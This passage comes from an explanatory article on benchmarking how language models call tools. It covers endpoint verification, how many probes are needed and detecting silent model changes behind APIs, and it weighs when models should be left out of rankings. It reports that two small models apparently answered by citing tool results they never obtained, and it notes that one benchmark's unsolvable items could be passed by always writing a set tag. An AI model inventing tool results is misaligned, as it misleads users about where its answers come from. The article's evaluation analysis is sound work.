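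Human labels let an evaluator test the official API instead of assuming that it is right, although the labels can also be wrong. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, publishes a verifier that marks whether each request should lead to a tool call and compares the endpoint with those labels. In June 2026, MiniMax's own API for its M3 model matched the labels 98.8% of the time.

MiniMax's results also show that the official API doesn't always score highest. In January 2026, the official API's schema accuracy for M2.1 was 96.6%, below the 98% that MiniMax expects of a correct deployment, while one outside host reached 100%. Another host reached only 84.6% and failed to return a valid response to 16% of requests, even with up to ten attempts.

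MiniMax's threshold for trigger similarity is 98%, so the vendor in the example above would pass Moonshot's test and fail MiniMax's. But the two thresholds are not comparable, because MiniMax's models called tools in about 83% of replies, and even an endpoint that always called one would score about 91%. MiniMax's requests may also leave less room for disagreement than Moonshot's.

MiniMax checks for some faults that the F1 score can't identify. It looks for replies that contain reasoning but neither text nor a tool call. It also checks whether the host sorts a schema's fields alphabetically before the model reads them, which MiniMax says can make complicated schemas harder for the model to understand.

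A passing result also covers only the settings tested. Fireworks reports that Moonshot's tool-calling test for Kimi K2.5 runs with reasoning turned off, so it could not have found a fault that appeared with reasoning on and the server under heavy load. About 1% of requests that required a tool ended in the middle of the reasoning, before the model reached the call. Fireworks fixed this by preventing the model from generating its end marker while it was still reasoning.

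### How many probes are enough?

An endpoint that leaks no calls during a test may still leak some later. If each call leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* probes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate. For small rates, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

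| Clean probes | Leak rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above about 26% |
| 46 | Above about 6.3% |
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 1,000 | Above about 0.3% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro passed all 46 of NVIDIA's probes, which rules out failure rates above about 6.3% if the probes were independent. But if the streaming and non-streaming versions of each scenario pass or fail together, the test had only 23 independent probes, and the bound would be about 12%. A test of 46 probes would also have a 63% chance of missing a fault like Fireworks' 1% problem.

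If every leak ends the task, an agent that needs 18 calls would fail about 17% of the tasks it would otherwise finish at a leak rate of 1% per call. Keeping that loss below 5% requires a leak rate under 0.28% per call, which takes about 1,050 probes without a leak to establish. The rule of three no longer applies once the evaluator sees a leak. One leak in 300 probes, for example, raises the upper bound on the leak rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

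Repeating a prompt gives a good picture of random variation but doesn't test new situations. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* lists 102 items in the MiniMax test. MiniMax's ten runs produce about 1,000 replies, but these cover only 102 situations.

*Beyond Fluent Generation* shows how much a narrow set of probes can miss. When Qwen2.5-1.5B always chose the most likely token, it succeeded on all 20 prompts for each of three tools, including the calculator and email. It failed all 20 weather prompts because of formatting errors, although it could usually copy the right values. With some randomness in the choice of tokens, its weather score rose to 70%. Hundreds of successful calculator probes would not have revealed the weather fault, so the evaluator should spread the probes across the tools and argument types in the benchmark.

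### What remains hidden on closed APIs

On a closed API, an evaluator usually can't see the model's raw output or the provider's parser, so an empty tool field is hard to explain. The evaluator can investigate indirectly by sending the same request in prompted mode, which bypasses the tool parser. If the model then writes a correct call as text, the native interface may be at fault, but the model may also have made different decisions in the two modes.

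Log probabilities are often unavailable as well. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned them. Even when an endpoint does return them, the provider decides which tokens to include and could leave out those that formed a tool call.

An outsider also cannot confirm that the provider is serving the model it evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model developers and seven hosting companies. They found that no developer published enough information to link an API response to the evaluation of that exact version. Only two developers published a central list of which dated version each alias pointed to, and none of the nine disclosed in its API responses how it had routed a request. The study relied on public information, so the developers may keep better records internally. Six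 of the nine also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage outside tests.

#### Detecting changes

To detect changes behind an endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so they compare averages from two periods and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them.

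For APIs that hide log probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. A small change to the model can noticeably alter how often each token appears.

Either method could miss a change that matters for tool calling. Neither a new tool parser nor a template change that affected only tool definitions would change the first token of a reply to "x". The method in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) is closer to what an evaluator needs. It sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts at intervals and looks for changes in the replies. An evaluator could do the same with the tool-calling probes.

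Running the probes before and after a benchmark would reveal a lasting change, but not a temporary one in between. It could also miss an endpoint that sends only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, a case that *API-TAIL* considers. Mixing the probes in with the benchmark requests and recording the time of each reply would give the evaluator a better chance of catching both problems.

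## When should a model be left out of the results?

When many of a model's tool calls fail to parse, the evaluator has to decide whether to publish its score. The score may reflect a software fault rather than the model's ability, but leaving the model out may hide a weakness that its users would run into. The strongest reason for leaving a model out is evidence that the evaluator's own software lost the model's replies. Some recent studies dropped models on weaker grounds, while others kept such models and warned readers about the scores.

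### The case for leaving a model out

A benchmark score is meant to measure the model, and a reply that the harness lost is not evidence about the model. The clearest example comes from a test of knowledge rather than tool use. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) tested models on actuarial exam questions, including 100 multiple-choice questions. The harness searched each reply for the letter A, B, C or D and counted a reply without one as wrong. Five models were marked wrong on every question because the benchmark's adapters could not find a letter in any of their replies. Schmidt attributes this to the models using up their token budget while reasoning, or to their replies arriving in a structure the adapter didn't expect. Schmidt ranked the other 50 models and named these five in an appendix.

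A score of zero on this benchmark is strong evidence of a fault. Random guessing would get about 25 of the 100 questions right, and the chance of getting none right is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion. One of the five was Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning, and the same model ran normally without it. The faults were in the benchmark's code and settings, so the models' customers would not have encountered them.

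A zero in a tool-calling test is hard to interpret, because a model that never calls a tool gets the same score as a model whose calls never parse. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,000 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, and ranked 19 of the models. In 750 of the questions, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns an invented value that differs from what the model may remember. A correct answer therefore shows that the model used the result.

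One of the three unranked models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, returned invalid raw tokens. Soni attributes this to a mismatch in the chat template or the detokenizer, the code that turns tokens back into text. It was reasonable to leave this model out, since garbled output from a broken setup can't show how well a model uses tools.

However, both studies removed only complete failures. If an adapter had lost 60 of a model's 100 quiz answers, Schmidt's rule would have kept the model in the ranking with a score of at most 40%. A partial fault like this does more harm than a complete one because a score of 40% is more believable than a score of zero.

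*ToolFailBench* could contain partial faults too. Its ranked models made no valid, executed call on 12% to 29% of the questions that needed one. The average was 15% for the six models that Soni reached through their providers' APIs and 21% for the 13 that ran on vLLM. The hosted models may be better at deciding when to use a tool, but some of the difference could also come from lost calls on vLLM or from the limit of 1,024 output tokens, which might stop a reasoning model before it makes its call.

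### The case for keeping it in

One argument for keeping a model's score is that users may encounter the same fault as the evaluator. This doesn't apply to Schmidt's adapters, but it is a good argument when the fault is in a provider's API or in widely used software such as vLLM. A company that plans to run the same model on the same server needs to know that a fifth of its tasks will fail, whichever component causes the failures. The argument weakens once someone fixes the fault, so a score kept for this reason should be reported with the software version.

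Leaving a model out can also hide a real weakness. Soni's other two unranked models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, had no cleanly executed calls on the questions that needed a tool. Yet some of their answers began with "Per" and a tool's name, followed by a plausible value. If the models never attempted a call, they were inventing tool results, which is one of the most serious failures a test like this can find. Soni describes the behaviour in an appendix, but readers who look only at the ranking will miss it.

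Soni suspects that the parser contributed to Mistral's missing calls and regards GLM as the cleaner example because its trace contains no calls. But the benchmark's traces record executed calls, tool results and final answers, so a call that GLM wrote and the parser missed would leave no executed call either. Only GLM's raw first replies could show whether it tried to use the tools.

Leaving out GLM and Mistral changes the open-weight average. Among the ranked models, the hosted ones used tools correctly on 80.2% of the questions that needed them, and the open-weight ones on 72.6%. Counting those two as zeros would lower the open-weight average to 62.9% and widen the gap from about 8 points to 17. The two averages would lead readers to different conclusions about how open models perform in general, and Soni's results don't show which is fairer.

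If the two models had been ranked, they might also have appeared to avoid unnecessary calls on the 250 questions that need no tool, only because their calls never ran. An evaluator who keeps such a model in the results should leave its results on those questions blank.

#### Exclusions without scores

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GroupTravelBench*, left out more models and had weaker evidence of a software fault. Their benchmark tests whether a model can plan a trip for two to six simulated travellers, who reveal their preferences in a group chat. The model has ten travel tools. The researchers ranked nine models and gave reasons, but no scores, for leaving out several others:

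| Models left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Malformed JSON, missing fields and arguments that broke the schema |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Wrong tool names, invalid parameters and repeated attempts |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B Instruct | The same searches repeated until many runs ended early |
| Llama 3 and Llama 3.3 | Usually no call in the required format |

A parser fault could explain the Llama failures, but probably not the Qwen3 ones. The reasoning versions of the same two Qwen3 models produced a travel plan in almost every run, so the harness could evidently handle this family's calls. Repeating a search without making progress is a failure of the model, so an agent benchmark should count it.

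The benchmark could probably have scored MiniMax's invalid arguments too, since *GroupTravelBench* already checks each call against its schema and records violations as errors. The Kimi case is less certain. Bandi and colleagues ranked Kimi K2.5 in *MCP-Atlas*, so it can complete tool tasks in at least one set-up, and earlier Kimi models had well-documented serving faults. Cheng and colleagues list only Qwen models as served with vLLM, so readers cannot check how they ran Kimi or which parser handled its calls.

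The ranking also contains models with similar problems. Between 13% and 27% of runs with Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.5-Plus ended in repeated tool calls, and Qwen3.5-Plus produced a plan in only 73.2% of its runs. The excluded models may have been much worse, but the paper gives neither their failure rates nor a threshold for exclusion, so a reader can't tell why they were left out when the Qwen models were ranked.

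Nevertheless, the paper suggests from the excluded models' failures that reliable tool use over many turns requires a sufficiently capable model. It contrasts those failures with the success of GPT-5.1, which ran without extended reasoning. The Qwen3 models fit this explanation poorly, because the researchers dropped the 235-billion-parameter model but kept the 4-billion-parameter Instruct model in the ranking, where it produced a plan in 89% of runs. Publishing the excluded models' results would have let readers judge the explanation for themselves.

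#### Choosing after seeing the scores

An evaluator who waits until after the runs to decide which models to exclude can bias the ranking without meaning to. If a well-known model scores surprisingly low, the evaluator looks for bugs, but the same score from an obscure model may look normal and go unchecked. After a few such decisions, the evaluator has fixed or excluded the well-known models' faulty results but left those of obscure models in the ranking.

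A company that publishes a benchmark of its own model has a stronger temptation to treat models unequally. It could drop a rival's model over a parsing problem while giving its own model a second attempt. Even if each decision were defensible on its own, the resulting table would be misleading.

Schmidt's exclusions are the least open to this suspicion because the same condition (no parseable answer to any question) applied to all five models. The exclusions in *GroupTravelBench* are more open to it because "a substantial fraction" of failed calls could mean almost any number.

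### Keeping the model with a warning

*TravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark by members of the same research team, kept models with formatting problems in its results. It tested models on real travel requests, including some that needed follow-up questions and some that the available tools could not fulfil. A later revision added three model families, which were run on vLLM with the recommended templates and parser settings.

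One paper describes Ministral 3 as having native tool calling and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.x as lacking it. The Gemma and Llama models often wrote malformed calls or wrapped them in Markdown, so vLLM could not parse them. The paper reports their scores anyway, but warns that the scores reflect both the ability to solve the task and the ability to format a call.

| Model | Multi-turn | Single-turn | Unsolvable | Overall |
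|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | 33.7 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.2 | 25.9 | 54.7 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.9 | 22.2 | 84.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4 | 5.8 | 90.3 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | – | – |

Keeping the Llama models in the results revealed a weakness that leaving them out would have hidden. Between a third and a half of the Llama calls that vLLM could parse broke the tool's schema, for example by giving a place name where the tool required coordinates. Ministral's rate was between 3% and 8%. Llama had trouble with arguments as well as formatting, so a better parser would have fixed only part of the problem.

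The warning is much less useful for the overall score. Llama 3.3 70B and Ministral 3 14B Instruct are almost tied, although Ministral scored about twice as high on the solvable requests. Llama made up the difference on the unsolvable ones, which count for a third of the total. Cheng and colleagues think the Llama models are more cautious about requests they can't carry out. That may be true, but a model passes an unsolvable item by writing a set tag in its first reply, so a model that always wrote the tag would score 100% on these items. Adding a few solvable requests with the same instruction would show whether Llama was being cautious or just writing the tag too readily.

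*TravelBench* also doesn't report how many calls failed to parse. The published error rates cover only calls that vLLM could parse and the harness could run. Readers know that the Gemma and Llama scores partly reflect formatting but can't estimate how much.

Leaving the row for Llama 3.1 8B blank is a sensible compromise, because the researchers could not get stable, usable results from the model. The same model did make calls in *ToolFailBench*, where it left out a needed call on only 21% of questions, although it also called tools on 98% of the questions that needed none. Llama 3.3 has a score in *TravelBench* but was one of the models left out of *GroupTravelBench*. Anyone who reports that a model "cannot call tools" therefore needs to name the server, the template and the kind of task.

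#### A table of supported features

A table of what each model supports can give readers a more specific warning. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) includes one that shows whether each model can generate a tool call and whether it can use the tool's response. All 13 models could generate a call, but three (Gorilla OpenFunctions v2, Command R and Command R+) could not use the response, so they could not complete any task that needed more than one call.

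For the two Command R models, the researchers ran the weights published on Hugging Face, which, as far as they knew, did not include a prompt template for tool responses. The missing feature in the table may therefore reflect the release rather than the models' ability.

The table helps explain why Command R+ scored 57.2 on tasks that needed one call but only 13.6 on tasks that needed several, while GPT-4o scored 87.8 and 80.1. The 13.6 mostly reflects the missing feature, so the 57.2 is a fairer measure of how well Command R+ chose and wrote its calls. Its overall score of 24.7 combines the two and is the least informative.

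But a list of supported features doesn't show every problem. Mistral 7B supported both features, yet it often treated a request for a tool as a request to write code. This gave it the highest score of all 13 models on tasks where the necessary tool was missing and the model was supposed to avoid making up a call. It scored 76.8, compared with 42.0 for GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues consider such high scores from weak models a side effect rather than a success.

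These models date from 2024, and an up-to-date table would need different columns. Columns for parallel calls, forced calls and the maximum number of tools would have helped explain results described earlier. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson and colleagues similarly reported three models separately because their native interfaces lacked features the comparison needed.

### How much could the lost episodes change the score?

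An evaluator who keeps a model still has to decide how to count the affected episodes. Suppose a model runs 200 episodes, 40 of which end in a call that the harness can't parse, and succeeds in 100 of the other 160.

| Treatment of the 40 episodes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 100 / 200 | 50% |
| Drop them | 100 / 160 | 62.5% |
| Treat their outcomes as unknown | From 100 / 200 to 140 / 200 | 50% to 70% |

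The 50% is the success rate of the whole system, including the server and the harness. It is the right figure for someone who plans to use exactly that system.

The 62.5% estimates what the model would score with a working parser. It assumes that the 40 lost episodes would have succeeded at the same rate as the others, giving 25 successes. This is often doubtful, because long tasks are more likely to lose a call and are usually harder. If only 10 of the 40 would have succeeded, the true figure would be 110 out of 200, or 55%. The estimate can also be too low. If the parser fails on one particular tool that appears in easy tasks, 35 of the 40 might have succeeded, giving 67.5%.

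The range from 50% to 70% needs no such assumption, because the lower end counts every lost episode as a failure and the upper end counts every one as a success. With *s* successes and *u* lost episodes out of *N*, the range runs from *s*/*N* to (*s* + *u*)/*N*, so its width is the share of episodes lost. Running more episodes doesn't narrow it. With 2,000 episodes and the same fault, random error would shrink by about two thirds, but the range would still be 20 points wide.

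The range shows whether the fault affects a comparison. A second model with no lost calls would be ahead if it scored 75% and behind if it scored 45%, however the 40 episodes would have gone. Both conclusions leave out random error, which the evaluator should add separately. If the second model scored 60%, the order would depend on whether more than 20 of the 40 episodes would have succeeded, so the evaluator should not rank one model above the other.

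Reading the lost calls can narrow the range. If 10 of the 40 contain a mistake that would have failed the task on any server, such as a refund to the wrong customer, the upper end falls to 130 out of 200, or 65%. Sometimes the range is too wide to be useful. Zhu and colleagues kept Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's score of zero in *AGIBenchmark*, but 64 of its 72 episodes ended in an unparsed call, so the range would run from 0% to 89%.

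### Alternatives to exclusion

#### Report prompted results separately

If a model's native calls don't work, the evaluator can run the same tasks with prompted calls and report the results in a separate column. This would be a useful test for GLM-4-9B. If it used the tools correctly when prompted, its score of zero would probably be due to the native format or its parser. If it still invented results, there would be good reason to attribute the score to the model itself.

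Prompted scores have to stay in a separate column, because a ranking that used them to fill gaps in the native column would mix modes, as MCPVerse's main table did with GPT-5. Ideally, the evaluator would also use prompted mode for a few models whose native tool calling works, to measure how much the switch alone lowers their scores.

#### Publish a compatibility rate

A compatibility rate is the share of the model's work that the harness could process. In the example above, it is 160 out of 200 episodes, or 80%. Multiplying it by the success rate in those episodes gives the overall score:

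0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50

All three figures are useful to publish, because two models with a score of 50% can have different problems. A better parser could help a model that loses a fifth of its episodes to the parser and succeeds in most of the rest, but not one that has perfect compatibility and fails half its tasks.

The compatibility rate can also be calculated per call. This makes small faults easier to see, but it requires the raw output, which closed APIs usually hide. *GroupTravelBench* publishes a similar measure, the share of runs that produced a plan, but failures such as loops also lower that share, so it doesn't isolate formatting problems.

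#### Repair the fault and run the model again

When the evaluator's own code is at fault, fixing it is better than excluding the model. Schmidt's system saves raw responses, so a corrected adapter might recover some of the lost quiz answers without new requests. Replies that ran out of tokens would need a new run with a higher limit. The other reasoning models should get the same limit, or the rerun models would have an advantage.

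After a server fault, the evaluator should rerun all 200 episodes, not just the 40 that failed. The fault may have affected the others in less visible ways, such as truncating an argument, and a mixture of results from two server versions would be hard to describe. Keeping the original result beside the new one shows how much the repair changed it.

Evaluators can also check for such effects in models that seem to work. In *TravelBench*, Cheng and colleagues ran two Qwen3 models through both vLLM's tool calling and Qwen-Agent, a separate framework for Qwen models. The Instruct version of Qwen3-30B scored 54.6 and 55.9, and the reasoning version scored 61.8 and 61.5. Differences this small make it unlikely that either framework was losing many calls. The paper does not report the same check for Gemma or Llama, where it would have been more informative.

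#### Fix the exclusion rule in advance

A rule written before the runs prevents the evaluator from choosing exclusions by their effect on the ranking. It might require the evaluator to inspect any model for which more than 5% of episodes end in output that the harness can't parse, then decide according to the cause:

| What the raw output shows | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Garbled text, or valid calls lost in the evaluator's own code | Repair and rerun. If that fails, list the model as "not measured" |
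| Valid calls lost in a server or API that customers also use | Keep the score for that system and publish the range |
| Malformed calls, wrong tool names or repeated calls | Keep the score, after checking that the prompt was correct |
| No attempt to call a tool | Keep the score, after checking that the model received the tool definitions |
| Not available | Publish the range and don't rank the model within it |

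The 5% threshold is only an example, and a benchmark with long tasks may need a lower one. Verification probes before the main run can find many of the faults while they are still easy to fix. The rule should apply to models with high scores as well as low ones, since lost calls can also raise a score.

Under this rule, Soni and Schmidt would still have left out the models with garbled or lost output, unless a repair worked. They would have needed to check GLM-4-9B's raw replies before deciding. *GroupTravelBench* would have kept the two Qwen3 Instruct models, probably near the bottom, and would also have included MiniMax-M2.5 if its malformed JSON came from the model.

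No exclusion rule will anticipate every fault. If an evaluator has to exclude a model late because of an unexpected fault, they can still name the model, publish its raw replies, and report any averages both with and without it.
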